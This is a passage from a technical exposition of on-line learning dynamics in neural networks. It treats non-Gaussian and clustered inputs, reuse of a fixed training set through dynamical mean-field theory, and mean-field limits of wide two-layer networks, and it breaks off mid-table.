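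dR_e/dt = 4(1 − 3Q₁)R_{e+1} + 8R₁T_{e+1},

dQ_e/dt = 8(1 − 3Q₁)Q_{e+1} + 16R₁R_{e+1}.

The unequal variances speed up the escape from R₁ = 0 but slow down learning afterwards. Near the start, when Q₁ is small, R₁ grows exponentially at a rate above 4λ₁. For a = 2 this rate is above 2.4 however many inputs there are, whereas equal eigenvalues with the same sum would give a rate of 12/N. After the escape, the directions with little variance slow the student's learning. Braun and colleagues prove that R₁ and Q₁ come within ε of their final values after a further time of order ε^(−2a/(a−1))·ln(1/ε), provided ε is not too small for the given N. The mean squared error of the individual weights barely changes until then.

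Braun and colleagues also simulated on-line gradient descent, with one example per step, a small learning rate and noisy outputs. The runs passed through the same phases as the gradient flow but fluctuated around it, and the fluctuations grew with a. Braun and colleagues attribute this to updates that concentrate along the few leading directions. The effective dimension supports this explanation, since in large networks it falls from 5.7 for a = 1.5 to 2.5 for a = 2 and 1.2 for a = 4. The simulations compare different values of a but not of N, so they do not directly test whether the fluctuations persist as N grows. Braun and colleagues leave a theory of the on-line case as an open problem.

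### Clustered inputs

In a Gaussian mixture, each input is a class centre plus Gaussian noise, as in the earlier classification tasks. The coordinates are dependent even if they are independent within each class, because knowing some of them helps to identify the class and so to predict the rest.

The fields are Gaussian within each class but not over the whole mixture, so the first claim holds only for each class separately. Take two equally likely classes centred at μ and −μ, with unit variance in every direction, and let S = w·μ. The student's field is ±S plus a zero-mean Gaussian variable of variance Q, and its excess kurtosis is −2S⁴/(S² + Q)². This equals −0.5 when S² = Q, regardless of the number of inputs. Adding the overlaps with the class centres to the order parameters restores closure, as in those tasks.

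The third claim still holds if the centres have bounded length. Mignacco and Mori scale the centres so that their overlaps stay of order one. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi prove a deterministic limit for mixtures in which each class has its own covariance matrix, if these matrices share their eigenvectors and have bounded eigenvalues. The largest deviation from the limit over a fixed learning time is below a constant times N^(−c), for any c < 1/2, with probability approaching one. The number of classes can grow like ln N if the centres are mutually perpendicular.

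Unequal variances change the lowest error the student can reach on such data. For two classes at ±μ with the same covariance C, this error depends only on μ·C⁻¹μ, which compares the separation of the classes with the noise in each direction. Suppose the variances are (i/N)^p and the squared components of μ are (i/N)^β/N. As N grows, μ·C⁻¹μ stays finite if p < β + 1 and diverges otherwise. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi find that the loss of logistic regression levels off at a positive value in the finite case. In the infinite case, the student increasingly relies on the low-variance directions, and for a range of exponents the loss falls towards zero as a power of the learning time. Parts of this analysis assume that certain averages along the trajectory stay close to each other, which they checked numerically but did not prove.

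### Inputs with a large mean

Heimel and Coolen wrote in *Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets* (2001) that even a very simple inhomogeneity in the inputs makes the generalization error neither self-averaging nor deterministic. They cite *Non-deterministic learning dynamics in large neural networks due to structural data bias* (Rae, Heimel and Coolen, 2000), which supports the statement for inputs with independent ±1 components that all have the same mean a. Dependence between coordinates therefore plays no part. The effect arises because the mean vector A = (a, …, a) has length a√N, which grows with N, whereas the class centres in the theorem for mixtures have bounded length.

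Let S = w·A be the student's overlap with the mean vector. An update with the perceptron rule changes it by

(η/N)·f·(A·ξ) = ηa²f + a term of order 1/√N,

because A·ξ is close to A·A = a²N. Each mistake therefore moves S by ηa² up or down, while R and Q change only by amounts of order 1/N. With a = 1/2 and η = 1, each jump is 0.25 in a network of any size. For a mean vector of bounded length, the corresponding change would be of order 1/N.

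Such a jump hardly changes the direction of w, but it changes the error considerably. Suppose N = 1000, a = 1/2, the teacher is perpendicular to A, and the student equals the teacher except for a small component along A that gives S = 0.25. This component has length 0.25/15.8 = 0.016, so the angle between student and teacher is 0.9 degrees. The arccosine formula would give an error of 0.5 percent. But the typical input has a large component along A, which adds about 0.25 to the student's field on every example. The student is wrong whenever the teacher's field lies between −0.25 and 0, which happens for 11 percent of inputs.

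S does not keep drifting in one direction, because the student's mistakes tend to correct it. Its average change per example is ηa² times the difference between the teacher's and the student's probability of answering +1, so a student that answers +1 too often makes mostly mistakes that lower S. But S settles into a distribution rather than to a single value. Rae and colleagues calculated this distribution and checked it in a single run with 400,000 inputs. Over a short period, S/√Q took only discrete values separated by the size of one jump, at the predicted frequencies. Over longer periods, the terms of order 1/√N add up to a random walk that blurs these values.

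R and Q remain deterministic in the limit. They change appreciably only over a number of examples proportional to N, and by then S has sampled its distribution many times, so the equations for R and Q contain averages over S. The third claim therefore fails for S and for the error, which depends on S, but still holds for R and Q. To close the equations, we need R, Q and the whole distribution of S.

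The fluctuations within a run fade at late times. The jumps keep the same size while the student grows longer, so their effect on the error shrinks. The remaining variation comes from the teacher. Its overlap B·A with the mean vector is a random number with standard deviation a when the teacher's weights are random. Using an approximation that replaces S by its average, Rae and colleagues find that at late times

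error ≈ 0.28·(1 − a²)^(−1/3)·exp[−(B·A)²/(3(1 − a²))]·α^(−1/3).

When the inputs have zero mean (a = 0), the formula reduces to the earlier result for the perceptron rule. For a = 1/2, the error is 11 percent lower for a teacher with B·A = 0.5 than for one with B·A = 0, and this difference persists for every N. Simulations with 1000 inputs agree with the formula.

If the starting weights point strongly along A, learning with the perceptron rule is delayed only briefly, because the rule removes the alignment within order √N examples, during which R stays constant. The Hebbian rule, which also updates after correct answers, does not correct the alignment in this way. If the teacher answers +1 and −1 unequally often, S keeps growing and the student stays aligned with A, so it does not learn. Subtracting the mean from the inputs would avoid the problem, but Rae and colleagues point out that in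 on-line learning the examples needed to estimate the mean are not available in advance.

### A random scale shared by all coordinates

Multiplying a Gaussian vector g by a random number invalidates only the first claim. Let ξ = τg, where the components of g are independent with variance one, and the scale τ is positive, independent of g and drawn anew for each input, with E[τ²] = 1. Images with varying contrast are a rough analogue. The coordinates of ξ are uncorrelated but dependent, because when one is large in magnitude, τ is more likely to be large, and so are the magnitudes of the others.

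As with the earlier elliptical inputs, the fields are not Gaussian. Their excess kurtosis is 3(E[τ⁴] − 1) for any weights and any N. If τ² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, E[τ⁴] is 1.25 and the excess kurtosis is 0.75.

The expected update still depends only on R and Q, because rotating the input space leaves the distribution of ξ unchanged. The fluctuations also vanish for large N if τ has enough finite moments. The squared length |ξ|² is close to τ²N, so it varies by order N between examples, but each example changes Q by only order 1/N, and the variation averages out over αN independent examples.

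The equations differ from those for Gaussian inputs with the same covariances, but only slightly for the perceptron rule. The signs of the fields do not depend on τ, so the arccosine formula for the error stays exact. The terms proportional to η are multiplied by E[τ], which is 0.966 in the example, and the η² term does not change.

For the linear rule, the η² term contains f²|ξ|²/N, which brings in the fourth power of τ. The error then follows

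dε/dα = −η(2 − ηE[τ⁴])·ε.

The largest stable learning rate is 2/E[τ⁴], which is 1.6 in the example, compared with 2 for a Gaussian model with the same covariances. At η = 1.8, the Gaussian model predicts that the error falls at a relative rate of 0.36, but the error actually grows at a relative rate of 0.45. If E[τ⁴] is infinite, these equations have no stable learning rate. The Gaussian prediction fails because the squared step depends on fourth moments, even though the loss is quadratic and all averages of products of two fields are correct.

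### When a matched Gaussian model fails

Two recent studies examine when a Gaussian model with the same means and covariances fails for weights that minimise a loss on a fixed training set. This setting differs from on-line learning, but the model fails in both for the same reason, which is that the field is not Gaussian.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study random features. A layer of p units with fixed random weights transforms a Gaussian input with d coordinates, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the units' outputs. Earlier work had proved that a matched Gaussian model predicts the errors correctly when p and the number of training examples are proportional to d. Wen and colleagues let both grow like d² and show that the Gaussian model then fails if the correct output depends on only a few directions of the input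 and either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

The reason is easiest to see for features that are products of two coordinates. A predictor built from them has the form x·Mx, where M is a symmetric matrix. In the eigenbasis of M, after centring and scaling, it is a weighted sum of squares, Σ_i m_i(z_i² − 1)/√2, where the z_i are independent standard Gaussians. If Σm_i² = 1, its excess kurtosis is 12·Σm_i⁴, which is 0.24 for fifty equal weights and 12 for a single one. If the correct output depends on one direction of the input, fitting it gives M one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding squared term never becomes Gaussian. A weight vector concentrated on one coordinate has a similar effect, but here the concentration is in the eigenvalues of M rather than in the individual weights.

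Wen and colleagues compared two targets for which the Gaussian model makes identical predictions: a cubic polynomial in a single projection of the input, and a polynomial with random coefficients over all coordinates. With d = 50 and 1,250 training examples, they trained with quadratic or hinge loss (a standard loss for classification) and tested with quadratic error or the misclassification rate. The Gaussian model was accurate in all four combinations for the random polynomial, but for the cubic polynomial it was accurate only when both losses were quadratic. To repair the model, they kept the important projection of the input unchanged and replaced only the rest with Gaussian numbers. They proved that the repaired model gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of losses and targets.

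Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, consider convex losses with n proportional to the number of inputs. They conclude that the trained student's field on a new input is approximately the input's projection onto the average weight vector over training sets, plus an independent Gaussian term. The field is therefore Gaussian in the limit only if that projection is. Part of the theory rests on an unproved extension of a comparison theorem for Gaussian data.

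The main example has 30 independent inputs, each with a two-peaked distribution, and 50 training examples with noisy outputs from a linear teacher. The training loss is a mixture of squared and absolute error. With squared error alone, the matched Gaussian model predicts the test performance correctly, even though the field is visibly non-Gaussian. The prediction is off as soon as the absolute error contributes. The squared error of a linear student depends only on second moments of the inputs and outputs, so at test time it is not otherwise affected by the shape of the distribution.

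Whether the Gaussian prediction holds under squared loss also depends on the inputs. Yaakoubi and colleagues assume a concentration property that keeps the variance of an input's length bounded as N grows. A random scale shared by all coordinates makes this variance grow in proportion to N, so their results do not cover such inputs. For these inputs, the Gaussian prediction fails even under the linear rule.

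## Training sets whose examples are used more than once

So far, each example has been used for only one update, but in practice training usually goes through a fixed set of examples several times. Let the training set contain p = cN examples, with c fixed as N grows, and let each step draw one of them at random. By learning time α, the number of times n that a given example has been used follows a Poisson distribution with mean α/c. Once α is comparable to c, many updates use an input that has already changed the weights, so the assumption that the input is independent of the weights fails for those updates.

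### The Hebbian rule on a fixed training set

In *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, Rae, Sollich and Coolen solve this case exactly for the Hebbian rule, which adds (η/N)·T·ξ to the weights, where T is the teacher's output. The updates do not depend on the student's weights, so for a student that starts from zero we can write

w = (η/N) Σ_μ n_μ T_μ ξ_μ,

where n_μ is the number of times the rule has used example μ.

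To find the field of a stored example, take the scalar product of w with its input. The example's own term contains |ξ|², which is close to N, so this term equals ηnT. The other terms contain products of two different inputs, which are only of order √N. Together they give a Gaussian number with mean Rb and variance Q − R², just as for a new input. The field is therefore

h = Rb + √(Q − R²)·z + ηnT,

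where z is a standard Gaussian number independent of b and n. The term ηnT always has the sign of the output that the rule was trained on, and it does not shrink as N grows. It is usually zero only if α is much smaller than c.

With noiseless outputs, R is the same as for new examples, ηα√(2/π), but the squared length becomes

Q = R² + η²α + η²α²/c.

The last term comes from reusing examples. Two updates on the same input have the same direction, so their lengths add instead of their squared lengths.

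Take c = 1, η = 1 and α = 3, so that the rule has used each example three times on average. Then R = 2.39 and Q = 17.7, and the student's error on a stored example depends strongly on n:

| Uses n | Share of stored examples | Error on these examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 15% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 22% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 22% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 17% | 5.6% |
| 5 or more | 18% | 2.2% |

The student gets 11.6 percent of the stored examples wrong (the training error) and 30.8 percent of new inputs wrong (the test error). Its error on stored examples that the rule has not drawn yet is also 30.8 percent.

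Over the training set, the excess kurtosis of h is −0.61, and more inputs do not bring it closer to zero. But a new input is independent of the weights, so its fields are jointly Gaussian in the limit and the arccosine formula still gives the test error.

In the simulations in *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, the distribution of stored fields starts as a Gaussian and develops two peaks by α = 4, and the measured histograms match the theory. These simulations use 10,000 inputs, c = 1/2, weight decay, and a teacher that gives the wrong output 20 percent of the time. *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I. General Theory* (Coolen and Saad, 1999) compares the Hebbian and AdaTron rules with the same number of inputs and c = 1/4. The two rules produce distributions with very different shapes, so no single correction to the Gaussian would work for both.

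Further passes do not remove the test error. After very many passes, the rule has used all examples almost equally often, so w points in the same direction as after one pass that uses each example exactly once. The error then approaches

(1/π)·arccos[ρ/√(ρ² + 1/c)], with ρ = E[bT] = √(2/π).

The final error is 28.6 percent for c = 1 and 12.0 percent for c = 10. Training on new examples also gives an error of 12.0 percent at α = 10. Weight decay of strength γ replaces 1/c with 1/c + γ/2, which raises the final error because recent draws count more than old ones.

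If the teacher's outputs are noisy but each stored example keeps the output it first received, R and Q depend on the noise only through ρ. Giving 20 percent of inputs the wrong output multiplies ρ by 0.6. Gaussian noise in the teacher's weights can produce the same ρ, and the test errors for the two kinds of noise agreed in simulations.

### Order of presentation and choice of examples

We can now repeat a training run either with the same training set, drawing its examples in a new order, or with a new training set. Self-averaging over the order means that, for a given training set, R, Q and the distribution of stored fields follow nearly the same curves for every order. If they also self-average over training sets, these curves are nearly the same for every set.

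Under the Hebbian rule with Gaussian inputs, we can calculate both contributions to the variance of R:

- from the order of presentation, η²(1 − 2/π)·α/N;
- from the choice of training set, η²(1 − 2/π)·α²/(cN).

If the teacher fields in a training set happen to be large, R increases more on every pass, so the choice of set contributes a variance in R that grows like α². This variance exceeds the variance from randomly drawing examples from the set once α exceeds c. For N = 1000, c = 1, η = 1 and α = 10, R is 7.98, with a standard deviation of 0.19 from the choice of set and 0.06 from the random draws. Both standard deviations vanish as N grows.

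For general learning rules, *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets* cites a proof that the fluctuations due to the order of the examples vanish, but it assumes self-averaging over training sets without proving it.

Neither kind of self-averaging makes the field of a single stored example predictable. The number of times n that the example is used stays random however large N is, and only the fraction of examples used n times becomes deterministic. The weights also depend strongly on the particular training set. In the example with α = 3, two students trained on the same set in different orders have weight vectors about 34 degrees apart. The angle is about 71 degrees for students trained on different sets, although all these students have the same R, Q and errors.

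### Why R and Q no longer close

The average update now involves an average over the stored examples, not over all possible inputs. For the Hebbian rule, the stored fields give

dQ/dα = 2η·[R√(2/π) + ηα/c] + η².

The term ηα/c is the average shift of the stored fields. R and Q do not determine it, because it depends on how the student acquired its weights. At c = 1 and α = 3, Q grows at a rate of 10.8 for the student in the example. For a student that reached the same R and Q by training on a different set and now starts training on this one, Q grows at a rate of only 4.8. Both rates are deterministic in the limit, so self-averaging still holds, but closure fails because the rates differ at the same R and Q.

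Most other rules are harder to analyse because f depends on the student's field. An update on one example then changes f when the rule uses that example again, and it also changes later updates on all other examples.

Luo and Wong, in *Dynamical and Stationary Properties of On-line Learning from Finite Training Sets*, treat this with the cavity method, which compares a network trained with a given example to one trained without it. In the network trained without the example, its field g(α) is Gaussian. Adding the example changes each weight only slightly, so its effect is approximately linear, and

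h(α) = g(α) + η Σ_r G(α, α_r)·f_r.

The sum runs over the example's earlier uses, at learning times α_r, and f_r is the value of f at time α_r. The response function G(α, s) is the fraction of a small change made to a weight at time s that remains at time α.

Under the Hebbian rule without weight decay, later updates do not depend on the weights, so G = 1 and the sum is again ηnT. Under the linear rule, later updates partly undo a displacement. If c is below 1, the stored inputs span only a fraction c of all directions, and training never changes the weights along the remaining 1 − c. G then falls from 1 to 1 − c instead of to zero.

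Luo and Wong tested the relation with the AdaTron rule on 1000 inputs and 300 examples. By α = 3, the rule had used one chosen example nine times, and that example's field jumped at each use. A second network received the same sequence but skipped that example. Subtracting the sum from the actual field in the first network gave a value that closely matched the field measured in the second.

### The distribution of fields as an order parameter

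To restore closure, Coolen and Saad add the joint distribution P(h, b) of the student and teacher fields over the training set to R and Q. This replaces two numbers by two numbers and a function. The equations for R and Q keep their earlier form, but the averages of fb, fh and f² are now averages over P. The distribution itself changes according to

∂P/∂α = (1/c)·(P⁺ − P) − ∂J/∂h + ½η²·E[f²]·∂²P/∂h²,

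where E averages over the stored examples. The three terms have different origins:

- The rule draws each example at rate 1/c, and its field then jumps by ηf. P⁺ is the distribution that would result if every example received one such update.
- Updates on other examples shift a field systematically, because their inputs are correlated with its own through the weights and the teacher. J is the resulting flow of probability along h.
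- The same updates also shift the field randomly, which spreads the distribution.

*Dynamics of Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, an earlier version by Coolen and Saad, expanded the effect of an update only to second order in the step. The field of the example just used jumps by a finite amount however large N is, and the expansion misses part of this jump. The missing part is of order η³/c, so it matters little for small learning rates or large training sets, and it doesn't arise in batch learning, which has no jumps. The 1999 paper includes the full jump.

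Coolen and Saad find that P evolves deterministically, as R and Q do, because its diffusion terms also vanish. To derive this, they evaluate P at a fixed number of points, take N to infinity, and only then let the number of points grow.

The equation is still not closed, because J depends on the products of different inputs. Dynamical replica theory closes it with two assumptions. The first, that R, Q and P obey closed equations, lets the theory calculate J as if all weight vectors with the current R, Q and P were equally likely. The second, self-averaging over training sets, lets it average J over the choice of examples. The replica method, a technique from spin-glass theory for averaging ratios of random quantities, then gives J as a function of R, Q and P. If the first assumption is false, the result is an approximation. The exact Hebbian solution served as a test of when the theory is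 exact.

### Correlations and responses at two times

Dynamical mean-field theory tracks the history of training instead of describing the present state in detail. Its order parameters include the correlation function Q(α, s) = w(α)·w(s), which compares the student's weights at two learning times, and the response function G(α, s). The theory describes the network by two random processes, one for the field of a typical stored example and one for a typical weight.

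The field follows the cavity relation above. The example is used at random times with rate 1/c. The Gaussian part g has covariance Q(α, s) between its values at times α and s, and covariance R(α) with the teacher's field.

For the weight, let v = √N·w_i and let v* = √N·B_i be the matching teacher weight. In outline,

dv = η·[a(α)·v + k(α)·v* + ∫₀^α M(α, s)·v(s) ds] dα + dX.

Here a is the average slope of f with respect to the student's field, and k is the average response of f to the teacher's field. The memory kernel M(α, s) measures how a change in an example's field at time s affects f at time α through the updates made in between. The noise X is Gaussian, and its covariance between times α and α′ is c·E[S(α)S(α′)], where S(α) is the sum of ηf over all uses of an example up to time α.

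Averages over the fields determine a, k, M and the noise in the weights. Averages over the weights determine R(α), Q(α, s) and G(α, s), which in turn determine the fields. In general, we therefore have to solve both sets of conditions together.

The Hebbian rule gives a simple check. Here f does not depend on h, so a and M are zero and k = √(2/π). Since S = ηnT, the noise has variance η²α + η²α²/c, which agrees with the exact value of Q − R². Its covariance between two times α < α′ is η²α + η²αα′/c. The second term arises because the same example pushes a weight in the same direction each time the rule uses it, which correlates the noise at different times.

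### What has been proved

In 2021, Celentano, Cheng and Montanari proved equations of this kind for gradient flow, where all training examples act on the weights continuously, so there is no random ordering. Gerbelot and co-authors later covered training where each step uses a random batch containing a fixed fraction of the training set. Practical training uses much smaller batches, which two papers from early 2026 address.

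Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, replace the random draws with continuous Gaussian noise that has the same mean and covariance. They prove that the weights and the stored fields of this approximate process follow the theory up to some finite time. If f is linear in the student's field, the result holds for any fixed time, and they expect but do not prove the same for nonlinear rules. They also compare the theory with actual stochastic gradient descent for logistic regression with 1024 inputs, 2048 examples and batches of 10. The training and test errors, averaged over ten runs, agree well with the predictions.

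Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, prove a theorem for stochastic gradient descent itself, covering any fixed number of passes and batches of one example or of any size that grows more slowly than N. The theorem assumes that the inputs have independent components with finite moments of every order and that f is smooth with bounded first and second derivatives. In the proof, they hold the gradients constant over short intervals, which turns training into an algorithm with a known high-dimensional limit, and shorten the intervals only after taking N to infinity.

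The theorem gives convergence with probability one over both the order of the examples and the training set. For smooth rules, it therefore proves the self-averaging over training sets that the earlier theories assumed. It does not cover the perceptron rule or the Hebbian rule with sign outputs, because f is discontinuous in both.

Fan and Wang also show that the Gaussian approximation generally has a different limit from stochastic gradient descent. The number of times an example is used, n, follows a Poisson distribution, which the approximation replaces with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. At α/c = 3, this would give about 4 percent of the examples a negative number of uses. For the Hebbian rule, R and Q depend only on the mean and variance of n, so the approximation gives them correctly, but it gives the wrong distribution of stored fields. For linear regression, Fan and Wang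 prove that the overlaps and errors of the two processes agree. For nonlinear problems, their simulations show that the two processes can reach solutions with different test errors, and the theory predicts these differences.

### Recovering the equations for new examples

When c is very large, reuse becomes rare and the memory terms disappear. By a fixed learning time α, the rule has used a given example at all with probability of only about α/c. Almost every stored field therefore equals its Gaussian part g, and M vanishes. The noise does not vanish, because its covariance contains the factor c, which compensates for the small probability of a use. Its variance becomes the sum of η²E[f²] over time, and noise at different times is independent. The weight equation reduces to

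dv = η(a·v + k·v*) dα + η√(E[f²]) dW,

where W is Brownian motion. Nishiyama and Imaizumi obtain this limit for the Gaussian approximation and Fan and Wang for both processes.

Multiplying the single-weight equation by v* or v and averaging over the weights recovers the on-line equations for R and Q. For Gaussian fields, integration by parts gives E[fb] = aR + k and E[fh] = aQ + kR, which turns the drift into the terms proportional to η. The squared noise gives the term η²E[f²]. For smooth penalties other than ordinary weight decay, Fan and Wang show that the single-weight equation still holds, but R and Q alone no longer determine its averages.

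The linear rule shows how the memory disappears as c grows. Let the student start from zero and let the teacher's outputs be noiseless. Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive an equation for the training error ε_D, half the mean squared difference between the outputs on stored examples. In the notation used here, it is

ε_D(α) = ε(0)·K₁(α) + η² ∫₀^α K₂(α − s)·ε_D(s) ds.

K_i(α) is the average of λ^i·e^(−2ηλα) over the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix of the stored inputs. Each update adds noise in proportion to the training error at that time, and this noise decays at different rates along different eigenvectors. The current training error therefore depends on all its earlier values.

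As c grows, all eigenvalues approach 1, so K₁ and K₂ become the same exponential. Differentiating the equation removes the integral and gives dε/dα = −η(2 − η)ε, the result for new examples. The largest stable learning rate is 2 for every c, because the integral of η²K₂ over all times is η/2. The size of the training set does affect the test error. With c = 1/2, the training error goes to zero at any stable learning rate, but the test error falls only to half its initial value because training has no effect in half of the directions.

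### Escaping from R = 0 by reusing examples

Memory can also help a student learn. When the information exponent is 2 or more, R stays at zero in on-line learning from random weights, in the limit and for any fixed α. Fan and Wang show that reuse can move R away from zero with a number of examples proportional to N.

The first update on an example shifts that example's field by an amount that depends on the teacher's output y. When the rule uses the example again, f depends on the shifted field and can contain higher powers of y. For y = b³ − 3b, the average of b·y is zero but the average of b·y³ is 324, so the second update can have an average component along the teacher even though the first has none. Fan and Wang's theorem requires a function that grows more slowly than this cubic, but the mechanism is the same.

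In the deterministic equations, R initially grows in proportion to α², because the share of draws that repeat an earlier example grows in proportion to α. This growth requires a suitable student activation, and Fan and Wang show that most choices work. It also requires that the average of b given y is not always zero. Phase retrieval does not meet this second condition because b and −b produce the same output, so its escape from R = 0 still depends on small fluctuations.

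In these models the learning curves stay deterministic when examples are reused, but predicting them requires a record of the past. For a perceptron trained on new examples, the current R and Q are enough to calculate the next step. With reuse, dynamical mean-field theory requires correlations and responses for every pair of earlier times. On a grid of 200 learning times, the correlation function alone has about 20,000 separate values.

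## Networks whose hidden layer grows

The deterministic equations for R and Q assume that the number K of hidden units stays fixed while N grows. Practical networks often have hidden layers at least as wide as their inputs, so theorists also study limits in which K grows at fixed N or both grow together.

### Averaging over neurons

Let the student's output be the average of its units' outputs, (1/K)·[g(h₁) + … + g(h_K)]. Renumbering the units does not change this average, so the error depends only on how the K weight vectors are distributed over the N-dimensional space of possible weights. Call this distribution ρ. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derive an equation for ρ from two functions:

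V(w) = −E[y·g(w·ξ)] and U(w, w′) = E[g(w·ξ)·g(w′·ξ)],

where y is the correct output. V is low for a unit that correlates with the correct output, and U is high for two units that duplicate each other. Gradient descent moves every unit downhill on

Ψ(w) = V(w) + the average of U(w, w′) over w′ drawn from ρ,

and the distribution changes according to

∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ).

The same kind of equation describes the density of a fluid. Units move through the weight space, but none appears or disappears.

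Each unit contributes only 1/K to the average in Ψ, so when K is large, a single unit barely changes the landscape in which the others move. Units that start with independent random weights therefore stay nearly independent, and the law of large numbers keeps their distribution close to the solution of the equation. The randomness of the examples disappears because the step size s goes to zero, so even a small movement averages over many examples.

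Mei and colleagues bound the deviation from the equation over a fixed time by a constant times √(N/K) + √(Ns), up to logarithms. The bound is useful if K is much larger than N and s is much smaller than 1/N. The second condition also removes the η² term. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) later relaxed the first condition in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, showing that the required number of units depends on the regularity of the data but not on their dimension.

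Solving an equation in N dimensions is impractical unless symmetry simplifies it. The 2018 paper includes an example in which a student with 40 inputs and 800 hidden units is trained to distinguish two Gaussian classes with the same mean but different widths. The data distribution is the same in every direction, so ρ depends only on the length of a weight vector. During training, the histogram of the 800 lengths closely followed the solution of a one-dimensional equation.

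| | Many inputs | Many hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| What is large | N, at fixed K | K, at fixed N |
| What is averaged | The effects of about N examples on each overlap | The contributions of K units to the output |
| What the equation describes | A few overlaps R and Q | The distribution of weight vectors |
| Type of equation | Ordinary differential equations | A partial differential equation in N dimensions |
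| Size of the fluctuations | 1/√N | 1/√K from the starting weights, √s from the examples |
| What stays random | Single weights | The weights of a single unit |

### When small overlaps add up

A student with K units and a teacher with M have KM overlaps R_im and K(K+1)/2 overlaps Q_ik. This gives 15 order parameters for K = M = 3, 15,050 for K = M = 100, and about 1.5 million for K = M = 1000. If K = M, the overlaps outnumber the student's KN weights once K exceeds about two thirds of N.

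The large number makes the equations expensive to solve, but it can also invalidate approximations that are harmless at fixed K. Suppose the student's weight vectors start as independent random vectors of length about one. The overlap between two different units is then about 1/√N, and the fixed-K theory sets it to zero. Take units with g(x) = x² − 1 and divide the sum of their outputs by √K, which keeps the total of order one. The variance of the output over new inputs is (2/K)·Σ_ik Q_ik², and its average over the starting weights is about

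2 + 2(K − 1)/N.

For K = 3 and N = 1000 the variance is 2.004, so ignoring the overlaps between units makes almost no difference. For K = N = 1000 it is almost 4. About a million overlaps, each of size 0.03, double the variance because their squares are all positive and cannot cancel.

If we divide the sum by K instead of √K, the same overlaps add only about 2/N to the variance, however many units there are. Bounding the largest deviation of any single overlap is then enough to control the error. If we divide by √K, we also need to know how the deviations combine.

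### Connecting the two limits

Veiga and colleagues use the factor 1/K and let the width K and the learning rate γ change with N. Each unit's gradient then also carries a factor 1/K, so one example changes its weight vector by s·f·ξ, with s = γ/(KN). The product sN, which measures noise relative to the gradient, equals γ/K. Making the network ten times wider therefore reduces sN as much as making the learning rate ten times smaller.

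The regions of their phase diagram are the step-size regimes described earlier, with γ/K in place of sN. The limit is gradient flow if γ/K tends to zero, the critical case if it stays constant, and noise alone if it grows more slowly than √N. Beyond that, a deterministic limit is not guaranteed. Widening the network at a constant learning rate therefore puts it in the gradient-flow region, where the student can approach zero error even when the teacher's outputs are noisy. One unit of time then requires KN/γ examples.

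For the theorem, Veiga and colleagues bound the expected largest deviation of any overlap, and this bound grows only like log K with the width K. The theorem still requires a Lipschitz drift. For ReLU networks, the condition that would ensure this requires linearly independent weight vectors. It is already unrealistic once units specialise, and it cannot hold when K exceeds N, because N dimensions contain at most N linearly independent vectors.

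The simulations support the fixed-width part of the diagram better than the growing-width part. With K = 8, M = 4 and γ proportional to N^(−1/2), the remaining error fell as a power of N with exponents between −0.46 and −0.50, close to the predicted −0.5. For growing K, the large number of equations made them too difficult to solve, so Veiga and colleagues show only simulations with N = 100. At this size the regions are hard to distinguish. For instance, students in the noise-dominated region ended with about the same error as students at constant γ and K.

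*From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the bound does not require large N. For Gaussian inputs, the overlaps follow the paper's equations whenever γ/(KN) is small and γ/K stays bounded, with an error of order √(γ/(KN)) at a fixed time. Many inputs, many hidden units or a small learning rate can each make γ/(KN) small. Once γ/K is also small, N drops out of the equations and matters only through the starting overlaps.

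To reach the many-neuron limit, Arnaboldi and colleagues reduce the number of equations, which otherwise grows like K². They split each student vector into a part in the space spanned by the M teacher vectors and a perpendicular part of squared length q_i. In the equations, they replace the directions of the perpendicular parts with independent random directions and average over them. This leaves M overlaps and the squared length q_i for each unit, or K(M + 1) numbers. A student with 1,000 units and a teacher with two then require 3,000 numbers instead of 502,500.

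They prove that this changes the error by at most order 1/√K at a fixed time, up to a logarithmic factor, if the starting weights have no preferred direction and the activation functions are smooth and bounded. When N is also large, they drop the overlaps between perpendicular parts, which adds a term of order 1/√N to the bound. They emphasise that the actual perpendicular parts need not be independent. The replacement works because each unit responds only to an average over the others.

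As K grows, the K(M + 1) equations become one equation for the distribution of units over M + 1 dimensions, which links the two limits. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) gives an example with a single teacher unit and trained second-layer weights. Two numbers describe each student unit: its output weight and its overlap with the teacher. The overlap between two student units is the product of their overlaps with the teacher.

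### Width proportional to the number of inputs

The reduction helps little if the teacher is also wide. Zhou and colleagues study this case, setting K = M and holding K/N constant as K and N grow. The teacher has random weights and noiseless outputs, and each step uses a new Gaussian input. Student and teacher each sum their units' outputs and divide by √K, so small overlaps can add up as in the example with g(x) = x² − 1. Each example changes a unit's weights by (2η/(N√K))·f·ξ, and the training rule then rescales all weights together to keep the units' average squared length constant.

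Instead of following every overlap, they follow the moments of the overlaps,

m_p(R) = (1/K)·Σ_im R_im^p,

and likewise m_p(Q) and m_p(T). For units of length one, the mean squared difference between the outputs is exactly

Σ_p c_p²·[m_p(T) − 2m_p(R) + m_p(Q)],

where c_p is the coefficient of the degree-p Hermite polynomial in g, scaled to variance one. The moment of degree p therefore shows how well the student has learned the degree-p part of the teacher.

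The moments change on different time scales. In the table, r is the lowest degree above two that appears in g. It is 3 for the hyperbolic tangent and 4 for the ReLU.

| Stage | Number of examples, without constants | What the student learns | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | N/η | The sum of the teacher's weight vectors | Closed equations for m₁ from a scaling argument |
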